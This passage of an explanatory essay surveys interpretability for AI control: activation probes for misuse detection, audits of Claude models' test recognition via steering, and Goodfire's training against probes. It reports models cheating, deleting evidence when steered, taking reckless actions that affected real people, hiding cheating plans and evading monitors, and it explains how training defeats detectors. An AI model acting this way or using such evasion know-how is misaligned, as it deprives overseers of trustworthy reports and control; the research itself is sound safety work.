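If the probe gives 2 and the Haiku monitor gives −3, the result is −0.25, so the monitor's score outweighs the probe's. Anthropic tried the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges sent on. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system needs about 1% extra computation. According to the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use systems that start with a probe.

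The evidence that the final system costs less is stronger than the evidence that it protects better. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts against it, and five in 569,000 attempts against an earlier two-stage system without a probe. At the earlier rate, testers would find 1.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time.

### Why rare misuse needs a second check

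Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, of which the probe catches 90. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 11 false alarms for each true one. In general,

share of alarms that are correct = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

where r is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here the share is 8%, even though the probe is right about 99.9% of harmless requests.

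A hypothetical second check confirms 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. The last row of the table is for a more sensitive probe, which catches 98% of harmful requests but flags 5% of harmless ones.

| Per million requests | Sent to second check | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 90 | 1,000 | 11 |
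| Probe, then second check | 1,090 | 81 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Sensitive probe, then second check | 50,100 | 88 | 500 | 6 |

With the original probe, the second check removes 99% of the false alarms and runs on only about 0.1% of the traffic, but nine more harmful requests get through. The sensitive probe catches most of those nine, but with 50 times as many false alarms.

These figures are optimistic because the only harmless requests that reach the second check are those the probe has already flagged. If the second check tends to flag the same harmless requests as the probe, it will wrongly confirm far more than 1% of them. Anthropic's probe and separate monitors tend to make different mistakes, which reduces this problem.

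The same arithmetic shows why DeepMind could not rely on its selected probe alone to decide which requests to refuse. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, the probe's detection rate on short attacks and false-alarm rate on ordinary coding prompts would produce about 77 false alarms for each correct one. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe alone only when its score was clearly high or low, and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made slightly fewer errors, although the error bars overlapped.

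Anthropic's system flags 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests per million. If only 100 per million were harmful, the system would wrongly refuse at least 400 of the 500 requests it flags. A company might accept one mistaken refusal in 2,500 requests. But the same evidence would be too weak to justify reporting those users to the police, because at least 80% of the flagged requests would be harmless.

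### Monitoring agents

Models increasingly work as agents that run commands and use tools, so a monitor has to follow what the model does as well as what the user asks. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that does this for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI, and describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe keeps a small running memory of the session and scores every token. They trained it on more than a million passages from simulated attacks, real use and commercial data suppliers. A language model labelled the passages by working through a written policy.

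The team set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. In new sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text. But the probe also flagged more harmless passages, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. The two were nearly equal at judging whether a session contained any misuse (94.1% and 92.6%). The probe's main advantage was locating the harm within a session, which lets a system intervene at the right moment and leave the rest alone.

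The language model, Kimi K3, raised fewer false alarms than the probe on other kinds of input. In 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, though Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole. On single requests, at a stricter setting, the probe caught 68% of harmful ones and flagged 2% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 58% and flagged 0.13%.

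A probe needs very little computation, but it still slows the service. With 64 simultaneous users, a probe that shared the model's four graphics processors cut output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss to 0.6% but lowered output per processor by about 20%.

Companies can also use such monitors on their own systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, before reviews by language models and people.

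### Detection without an explanation

None of these monitors required engineers to understand how a model recognises an attack. They supplied labelled examples, and training found weights that separate them. In the two-dimensional example, the first activation might be high because the model has detected harmful intent, or because the request contains words like "exploit". The probe works equally well either way until somebody uses those words innocently. Barez and colleagues accordingly list probing separately from mechanistic methods.

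A high test score doesn't show what a probe has detected. Researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that a monitor can reach an AUC of 0.998 without identifying malicious content. Alfano and colleagues found a milder problem when they trained the same kind of probe with one label per session instead of one per passage. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score for recognising harmful sessions rose from 0.947 to 0.958, but its score for picking out the harmful requests fell from 0.900 to 0.641.

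*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors depend on the computation that produced a behaviour. In one task, the user hinted at an answer before a model judged whether the writer of an online anecdote had behaved badly. The monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's judgement. The team trained some monitors on activations from the original run and others on activations from a replay, in which the same model processed a paraphrase of the text, the text in a different format, or the text after an added instruction.

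Across four models, monitors using the original activations reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The best altered replays came within about 0.01 of that, while paraphrases gave 0.87 to 0.91. So most of the useful information was available without the original computation. The original activations helped more when a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that they hold some information about causes. All the monitors used the model's own activations, so the experiment doesn't show that reading the text alone would work as well.

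### Do sparse autoencoder features help?

Probes might work better on sparse autoencoder features than on raw activations. In 2024, Anthropic researchers suggested on Transformer Circuits Thread that a feature-based classifier might be useful even if it were no more accurate, because people could interpret it.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes trained on up to 1,024 examples, split equally between classes, and found that adding feature-based probes to the methods researchers could choose from made results slightly worse. With plenty of balanced data, an ordinary probe can find the right direction itself, so splitting the activations into features first offers little. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that feature-based probes beat ordinary ones when little computing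 power was available at the time of use. When more was available, it recommended asking the model a question about the text and probing the resulting activations.

The Gemini, Claude and Beam monitors all read activations directly, without sparse autoencoder features. Neel Nanda, who advised the Gemini project, writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that attempts to reverse-engineer models completely had disappointed his team at DeepMind. The team now starts with the simplest methods, including probes, and tries more complex ones only when those fail.

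### How much explanation control needs

Monitoring a model for misuse requires only a signal that reliably accompanies misuse, while repairing its design requires knowing which part to change. Similarly, regulators could measure a drug's effect on the heartbeat without knowing which ion channel it blocked. If control generally requires less explanation than design, people can improve control while they still understand little about how models work, but little of that improvement would come from mechanistic understanding.

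The contrast with design is also weaker than it seems, because designers often work without explanations too. In two automated searches, people needed a good test more than a theory. Google's *Primer* search found a useful convolution by trying many changes. DeepMind ran a similar search over about 2,500 probe designs and closed about half the gap in error between a standard probe and the best one.

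Engineers who can't explain why a probe works can't easily predict where it will fail. DeepMind found the weakness on long prompts through testing. A probe fitted to one model's activations also won't necessarily work on the next model. An explanation might show which changes in the input or the model would break the signal the probe uses. For now, companies rely on more varied training data and repeated tests.

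For control, these probes have one clear advantage over the findings that changed model design. They don't change the model's weights, so they add nothing to what it can do. They may still help capability indirectly, since cheaper monitoring and fewer mistaken refusals make a powerful model easier to sell.

### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did the explanation come before the working thing?** No. The models and the probes both work, and nobody yet has a full account of how a model recognises a harmful request.
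2. **What did people first use the explanation for?** Researchers first used probes to study what information a network's layers contain. Google and Anthropic then used them to detect misuse, which is control.
3. **Would the gain have come without it?** Most of the detection would have, because separate language models often do about as well. The large saving in cost depends on access to activations, but not on a mechanistic explanation of them.
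4. **What besides knowledge did control require?** It took labelled examples, a policy on what counts as misuse, a second check, and a company willing to refuse some customers by mistake. It also requires control over the running model, since anyone who runs their own copy of an open model can leave the probe out.

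## Looking inside models before release

Google's and Anthropic's monitors are designed to detect users who want to misuse a model. Before release, a company also has to find out whether the model itself will lie, cheat or ignore its instructions. Companies mostly do this by putting the model in test situations and observing what it does. But a model can recognise a test and behave better in it than in real use. An audit that also examines activations might catch problems that don't show up in the model's behaviour during tests.

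### A planted flaw

Nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's faults, so auditors who find nothing can't tell whether they missed something. Anthropic avoided this problem in an experiment described in Amodei's 2025 essay by having a "red team" deliberately train a flaw into a model. Amodei's example is a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. Several "blue teams" then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Multiple teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

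This shows that the tools can help, but not that any team needed them. That would take a comparison with equally skilled teams that lacked only the tools, and Amodei reports none. The exercise was also easier than a real audit, because the blue teams knew there was a flaw to find, whereas auditors of a commercial model have to decide when to stop looking. Amodei claimed only that the exercise gave Anthropic practical experience with methods that still had to be scaled up.

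### A model that recognises tests

Later in 2025 Anthropic audited a model it was about to release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the work as the first audit of a leading language model's internals, to the company's knowledge. (A system card is the report on abilities, tests and risks that a company publishes with a model.)

As training went on, Sonnet 4.5 wrote increasingly often that it was being tested. Models rarely do anything harmful after writing this, so a good test score may partly reflect the model's recognition of the test, and the model may behave worse in real use. Researchers could ignore every run in which the model writes that it is being tested, but that fails if it sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it.

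To look for silent recognition, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the model's middle layer and compared an early snapshot, saved partway through training, with the final model. In scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, some of the features that grew most represented fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. For one set of scenarios, the team measured the features only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the growth there didn't merely reflect the model's own remarks about tests. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

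The team also exaggerated the difference between an older model and the new one, using their logits, the raw scores that each gives to possible next tokens:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Suppose the old model is equally likely to begin by calling the situation a test or by starting the task, and the new model scores the first option 1 point higher than the second. The chance of calling it a test then rises from 50% in the old model to 73% in the new one. Amplification with α = 1 widens the gap to 2 points and raises the chance to 88%. In one scenario, an assistant could avoid being replaced by falsifying sales records. Sonnet 4.5 listed the pressures on it before it identified the test, while the amplified version identified it almost at once.

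### Suppressing the recognition

A feature can grow without affecting what a model does, so the team used steering to test for an effect. To find a direction for fiction, they recorded the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtracted those at the end of "The following is a real scenario." While the model worked through a test, they subtracted a multiple of this direction from the activations at every token. They tried four directions of this kind and ten sparse autoencoder features. A small multiple changed nothing and a large one made the model write nonsense, so they adjusted the multiple by trial and error and excluded garbled answers.

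| Scenarios | Called it a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Highest rate of misaligned actions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the synthetic temptations, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them, but not all, also led to misaligned actions, mostly at rates of 1 to 5%. In one scenario, the model played an AI assistant that had been giving its company's trade secrets to students, and it had a chance to delete the evidence before an inspection. Without steering, it refused to delete the evidence and didn't mention a test. When the team steered it away from "undergoing testing" and towards "having a conversation", it did its routine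 work and then deleted the files.

To check whether any strong disturbance would make the model behave badly, the team also steered it along ten random features at the same strength. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but took no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the chosen features mattered. The evidence is weaker for the four directions built from pairs of sentences, because the team had not set them to the same strength as the features. Luck may also have inflated the 8–9% figure, since it is the highest of 14 results.

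Without any steering, Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the synthetic temptations. Sonnet 4.5 took none, and suppressing recognition raised its rate to at most 8 or 9%. In the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%, and suppressing recognition raised Sonnet 4.5's rate by only a few points. Recognition may therefore explain most of the improvement on the synthetic temptations but little of it in the sabotage scenarios.

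Steering may also have done more than stop the model from recognising the test. The steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering, so steering may have impaired its judgement. A direction might also combine recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, although the sentences used to build the directions didn't mention right or wrong. The team therefore checked whether the features were related to misbehaviour without steering, by running an earlier snapshot of the model ten times on each of the 100 prompts. In the runs where the model didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only weakly, though better than chance.

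Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounts for some of Sonnet 4.5's better behaviour but not all of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* reaches a similar view from the behavioural results, which also improved in situations where the model couldn't tell it was being tested. Anthropic's team found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had grown. They suspect that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its principles, but they didn't establish the mechanism.

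### Putting activations into words

Steering can only test a suspicion that researchers already have. *Natural language autoencoders*, a newer method from Anthropic, lets them read activations without choosing a concept in advance. One copy of the model, V, turns an activation *a* into a short text. Another copy, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

‖a − R(V(a))‖²

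A sparse autoencoder works in a similar way, but passes the information through a list of features instead of a text.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the autoencoders' texts indicated that Claude Mythos Preview was considering how to avoid detection while it cheated on a training task. The texts also led researchers to the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

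The formula rewards any text that lets R rebuild the activation, even if the text is false. If V writes "the user is a nurse in Leeds" when the activation holds only "the user works in medicine", R may still rebuild it well by ignoring the invented details. Anthropic used an earlier tool of this kind, the activation verbalizer, on Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that work, the tool may invent things, so the researchers treated a concept as well supported only if it kept appearing across many tokens. This check helps filter out random errors, but not a mistake that V makes every time.

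### The system cards of 2026

Evidence from inside the model became a regular part of Anthropic's releases. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published in April, has a section on the model's internals that includes large-scale monitoring of training. According to *Section 4b* of an outside summary of the card, a program sampled transcripts from training and picked out those in which features for deception, cheating or distress were in the top 1% of their range. It then grouped these transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. Such a cut-off always selects about one transcript in 100 for each feature, even if the model has done nothing wrong, so researchers can use it to decide what to read first but not to measure how often the model misbehaves.

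In June, the card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic added that its interpretability analyses showed the model was aware at the time that these actions were wrong. It is hard to tell a mistake from a knowing violation by behaviour alone. The distinction matters because clearer instructions may prevent a mistake but are unlikely to stop a model that already knows it is breaking the rules.

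The finding did not prevent problems with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

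Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September. It raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of models' behaviour in incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had already reported evidence of knowing recklessness from inside models, but that evidence was not what changed the estimate.

There is also no clear case of Anthropic holding back a model because of something it saw inside. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 after an audit that led it to call for more realistic tests. For its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it chose not to report full results from a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and financial crime, because it no longer trusted the scenarios. The model had openly said that they were tests, so this decision didn't depend on interpretability either. The clearest repair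 was to Opus 4.6's training data. The fault was a nuisance rather than a danger, and finding its cause made the model more useful and more predictable, so it counts towards both capability and control.

### What behavioural tests can do alone

By November 2026 Anthropic was reporting how often its models silently recognized that they were being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

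cheema, who writes on LessWrong, objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives almost no estimate of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% therefore can't be used to correct the audit's other results. The Sonnet 4.5 team had measured the effect on behaviour a year earlier. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model's internals could largely tell tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

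A simple behavioural experiment can measure part of the effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task on which they tended to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. (Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards.)

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
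|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The author stresses that the work took only a couple of days, and the table covers a single task. Still, anyone who can send prompts to the two models could repeat the experiment. It makes the model more certain that it is being tested, whereas auditors mainly want to know how it behaves when it is sure it isn't. A line claiming the situation is real may not convince a model that suspects a test. The main advantage of steering here is that it can reduce the suspicion directly.

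Reading a model's written reasoning is another low-effort alternative to inspecting activations. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without alerting a monitor. It escaped detection in about 1.5% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning but not its activations, and in 43% when the reasoning was hidden. Written reasoning may become less informative, since Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning denser and harder to follow than that of earlier models. If that continues, internal evidence will become more valuable.

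### Can interpretability detect most problems by 2027?

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Neel Nanda replied that interpretability was unlikely to provide highly reliable safeguards against deceptive AI, though he had once hoped it would. He disputed the common argument that a deceptive model can fake its behaviour but not its thoughts. He agreed that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but thought people were holding interpretability to a lower standard. Superposition and errors in the tools prevent confident conclusions about a model's internals even when the model isn't trying to hide anything.

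Nanda was pessimistic about behavioural methods too, at least for AI far more intelligent than people. He recommended combining several imperfect methods that fail in different ways. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an internal check misses half. If the misses are independent, the two together miss 5%. That is an improvement, but Nanda used "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To cut the misses from 10% to 0.1%, the internal check would have to catch 99% of the dangerous models that the tests missed.

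The two men set different standards, so both could turn out to be right. An audit method that finds five out of five planted flaws probably meets Amodei's standard of finding "most" flaws, because a method that finds only half of such flaws would find all five about 3% of the time. A method would have to find about 3,000 planted flaws without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in 1,000.

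2027 is weeks away, and the known successes are still individual cases. They don't give a detection rate across many kinds of problem, so they can't show that Amodei's aim is close. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe undetected problems are unlikely, based partly on the company's alignment assessment. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can handle the important failures that behavioural methods miss. Nanda's doubts about high reliability have held up so far, and it is not yet clear whether Amodei's more modest aim will be met. An internal check is trustworthy only if developers keep it out of training.

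### Should the law require it?

In 2025 Amodei thought it too early to require companies to inspect their models' internals, because it was unclear what such a law should require. He preferred making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release, and noted that Anthropic had suggested a disclosure rule for California. That September California passed such a law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, but lets them choose their methods. Companies that inspect their models' internals may describe the results in these documents, but the law doesn't require the inspections.

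Amodei's reason is still persuasive. Drug regulators can apply a threshold of 10 milliseconds because laboratories agree on how to measure a QT interval. The Sonnet 4.5 team chose its steering strengths by trial and error, and another team might have chosen differently and found a different rate of misbehaviour. A legal limit of, say, 5% on that rate would mean little until researchers agree on the procedure.

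A law could more easily require companies to give outsiders access. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release through the model's ordinary interface and asked Anthropic for information. That was enough to evaluate how well the model could do AI research, but an outsider repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment would need the activations and earlier snapshots. Unless outsiders can get these, the public has to rely on companies to inspect their own products. Anthropic itself recommended in the Sonnet 4.5 card that audits of internals become a standard part of testing before release.

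### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did the explanation come before the working thing?** No. Sonnet 4.5 already worked when researchers found that recognising tests affected its behaviour. But they found this before the release, when Anthropic could still have acted on it.
2. **What did people first use the explanation for?** They used it to judge how far to trust a safety test, which is control. Tracing Opus 4.6's language fault to its training data served capability too.
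3. **Would the gain have come without it?** Some of it would. Models often said aloud that they were being tested, and changing one line of a prompt can reveal a large effect. Steering added an estimate of what silent recognition was hiding.
4. **What besides knowledge did control require?** It took access to activations and earlier snapshots, controls such as the random directions, and more realistic tests. It also requires somebody who is able and willing to delay a release when an audit finds a problem.

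## Using interpretability to train models

Misuse probes and pre-release audits only observe a model. Goodfire wants to use the same kind of evidence during training to decide what the model learns. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, calls this intentional design and promises both more control over models and faster learning. Critics fear that training models this way would ruin the tools auditors rely on.

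Developers currently choose data, train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. McGrath wants them to see what each example would teach the model and choose which parts to keep.

### Splitting an update into features

McGrath gives the example of a text with simple arithmetic written in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic, as the trainer wants, but it also learns the unwanted habit of talking like a pirate all the time.

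Goodfire first computes *d*, the change in the activations that would reduce the model's error fastest. A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active, and each feature gets a score:

score of feature i = average over tokens of [activation of i × (fᵢ · d)]

Here fᵢ is the feature's direction, so the score is high when an active feature points the same way as the change.

Suppose a model has two activations on a single token. The arithmetic feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and the pirate-speech feature has direction (0, 1) and strength 3. If d is (0.3, 0.4), the arithmetic feature scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and the pirate-speech feature scores 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The trainer wants to keep the arithmetic part of d, (0.3, 0), and discard the pirate-speech part, (0, 0.4).

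When Goodfire split a real update this way, it found that the text had also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So". Nobody could review millions of examples by hand, so McGrath proposes that a language model read the feature labels and choose among them by following written principles. A user's complaint about pirate speech could then lead directly to a change in the weights.

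### Why deleting the pirate direction fails

Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate part of every update fails, because the model learns another way to produce pirate speech.

Suppose pirate speech can come from two parts of the model, with strengths a and b, and the texts call for a total strength of 4. Training reduces the error

(4 − a − b)²

Both strengths, a and b, start at 0, and ordinary training raises them equally until each reaches 2. If the trainer deletes every update to a, then a stays at 0, but training corrects the remaining error by raising b to 4. The model talks like a pirate as much as it would after ordinary training, even though the feature the trainer was watching shows no change.

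McGrath writes that better algorithms exist, but the essay doesn't describe Goodfire's own, and no title on Goodfire's list of publications up to June 2026 mentions such an algorithm. He also concedes that the pirate problem has ordinary solutions, such as generating arithmetic answers in plain English.

### Preventative steering

One published method avoids the problem by supplying the unwanted trait during training. Researchers find a persona vector, a direction in the activations that represents a character trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model trains on data that would teach the trait, then stop adding it after training. In the pirate example, supplying a strength s changes the error to (4 − a − b − s)², which leaves less for the weights to learn.

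| Method | a | b | Supplied during training | Pirate speech afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Delete updates to a | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Supply some of the trait | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Supply all of it | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Results in real models are less neat. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the method on three open models. Training on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination raised the trait's score from 4–34% to 89–100%. The team then repeated the training with steering. The table shows the results at the strongest steering setting and the share of harmful requests that succeeded after training on the hallucination data.

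| Model | Sycophancy with steering | Hallucination with steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering only partly suppressed the traits. It hardly affected general ability, with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, varying by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs. But steering against hallucination changed the models' refusals far more than their hallucination. Tang and colleagues suspect that this steering mostly repaired damage, because the hallucination data had itself made the models much more willing to help with harmful requests.

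Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On the largest model, safety did not change on one test, improved on a second, and worsened on a third, where compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the differences may be noise. Still, a trainer who checked only the target trait and MMLU would have missed all these changes.

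### A probe as a reward

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes Goodfire's best-documented experiment, in which the team tried to make Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT invent fewer facts. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens those that earn the most reward. Probes supplied the reward, and the team did not split updates.

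1. Gemma answered questions from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, marked which claims were false.
2. The team trained probes on Gemma's activations to find factual claims and predict which were false.
3. When these probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it, and write a response.
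4. Two more probes, trained to imitate Gemini's judgements, scored the retractions and corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text.

The reward was a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The three scores are multiplied, so a correction that scores 0.9, 1 and 0.8 earns 0.72. Gibberish with a perfect probe score earns nothing if its legibility score is 0.

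The finished system, which chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of every 100 hallucinations the original would have produced, 10 disappeared because the trained model hallucinated less even without corrections. Another 35 disappeared because the system inserted corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which apparently made Gemma hallucinate less in the rest of the answer. Successful corrections and retractions removed the other 13.

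Most of the reduction therefore depends on running the probes alongside the model, since without them a user would see only the 10% improvement. The untrained Gemma showed a reduction of roughly 31% when the team gave it the same monitoring and inserted its corrections, so training accounted for perhaps half of the total.

General ability barely changed, with scores on nine of ten standard tests moving by a point or less and MMLU falling by two points. The model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 on average, against 63.6), so it wasn't simply avoiding them. But the probes caught only 56% of its hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42% of those. Repeated corrections occasionally made an answer incoherent. Gemini also graded the final results, so any systematic mistakes in its labels could have carried over into the grading, although the team checked samples by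 hand.

### Which capability claims have support?

Goodfire makes two claims about capability. It expects models to learn from fewer examples, because feedback in words carries more information than a single score, and to get "a dramatically better return to scale", meaning more improvement from the same amount of computing. The hallucination experiment does not establish either claim, because it didn't measure how many examples or how much computing another training method would need for the same result.

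Prasad and colleagues did show that internal signals can make rewards much cheaper. They spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. Asking Gemma to grade its own corrections in words would also have been cheap, but when the team used each method to choose among 256 attempts, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's.

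Rewards that take little compute could serve capability or control. The team suggests using them to reduce sycophancy, and also to shorten a model's code or reasoning without hurting its performance, which would make the model more efficient.

In later work, Goodfire instead searched the training data for examples that teach unwanted behavior. Ai2, which publishes its models along with their training data, described the work in September 2026. Training on pairs of answers, one labelled as preferred and the other as rejected, had improved Ai2's Olmo model in general but made it more willing to help with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the damage to examples in which the preferred answer complied with such a request. It then tested changes meant to undo the harm and keep the improvement. If developers can do this before a full training run, they may avoid an expensive failure and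 preserve a safeguard.

### How training can defeat a detector

A model can earn a good score from a detector by dropping the bad behaviour or by hiding it. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a forum thread about the proposal, argues that training against any interpretability tool eventually ruins the tool. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview with McGrath and Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, describes a precedent in which OpenAI experimented with punishing a model when its written reasoning contained plans to cheat. Cheating fell at first but returned with more training, and the plans no longer appeared in the reasoning.

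Training defeats a probe most easily when the training signal passes back through the probe. Take a probe with weights (2, −2) and a constant of −1. Activations of (2, 0.5) give a score of 2, which triggers the probe. The probe's weights determine exactly which direction of change lowers the score, so training can shift the activations to (1, 1.5), which gives −2. If later layers adjust to the shift, the model behaves as before without triggering the probe. McGrath calls this method an "extremely bad idea" and says the research organisation FAR.AI tried it and saw it fail immediately.

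Goodfire's frozen copy removes this shortcut because the trained model's own activations don't affect the reward. The model gets only a score for its text, so to cheat, it would have to find by trial and error which false statements the frozen probe rates as true. Learning to write better corrections seems to have been easier in the hallucination experiment.

This defence doesn't cover the splitting of updates. A participant in the thread objects that trainers don't understand every feature, so the pressure moves to parts of the model they can't read, as it moved from a to b in the pirate example. Another participant is more hopeful about internal rewards in general, because people seem to feel rewarded just for believing that a distant friend is happy, and human compassion usually lasts a lifetime. But he thinks researchers still lack a theory of which internal rewards are safe to build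 into AI.

### Which detectors have survived

In the hallucination experiment, the reward probes were still useful after 360 steps of training. Using them to choose among 32 attempts at a correction gave essentially the same success rate whether they were run on the original model's activations or the trained model's.

*Drop the Act* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning that a model writes for show after it has settled on an answer. Training with a probe reduced such reasoning in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On coding problems, the frozen probe still perfectly separated reasoning written for show from genuine reasoning. The labels for this test came from making the model answer early, so they didn't depend on the probe.

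Further training can make a probe's cutoff wrong even if the probe still ranks cases well. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe that gave a positive score when a model could derive an answer from the information it had. The model then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded checkable answers. In ten runs that ended in bluffing, derivable cases averaged between +22 and +27, and underivable ones between +2 and +13. The probe still ranked a derivable case above an underivable one 92–99% of the time, but with its original cutoff of zero it would classify the average underivable case as derivable. Although nobody had trained the model to fool the probe, developers would need new labelled examples to find a new cutoff.

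These successes all involve behaviour that researchers can check in some other way. They can use a web search to find out whether a claim is false, but they have no comparable test for whether a model intends to deceive. If a probe stopped detecting deception after training, developers couldn't easily tell whether the model had become honest or had learned to evade the probe. In the interview, Balsam advised against using these methods to make models less deceptive for now, and McGrath thought they weren't ready for training the most advanced models. McGrath also said that with more training Gemma became incoherent before it evaded the probe, so the experiment can't show how a stronger model would respond to further training.

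### A check kept out of training

Critics also want independent evidence that training worked, and a probe used in training can't provide it. Amodei compares his planned "brain scan" for models to a doctor scanning a patient before treatment and again afterwards to see whether it helped. The second scan is informative only if training didn't teach the model to pass it.

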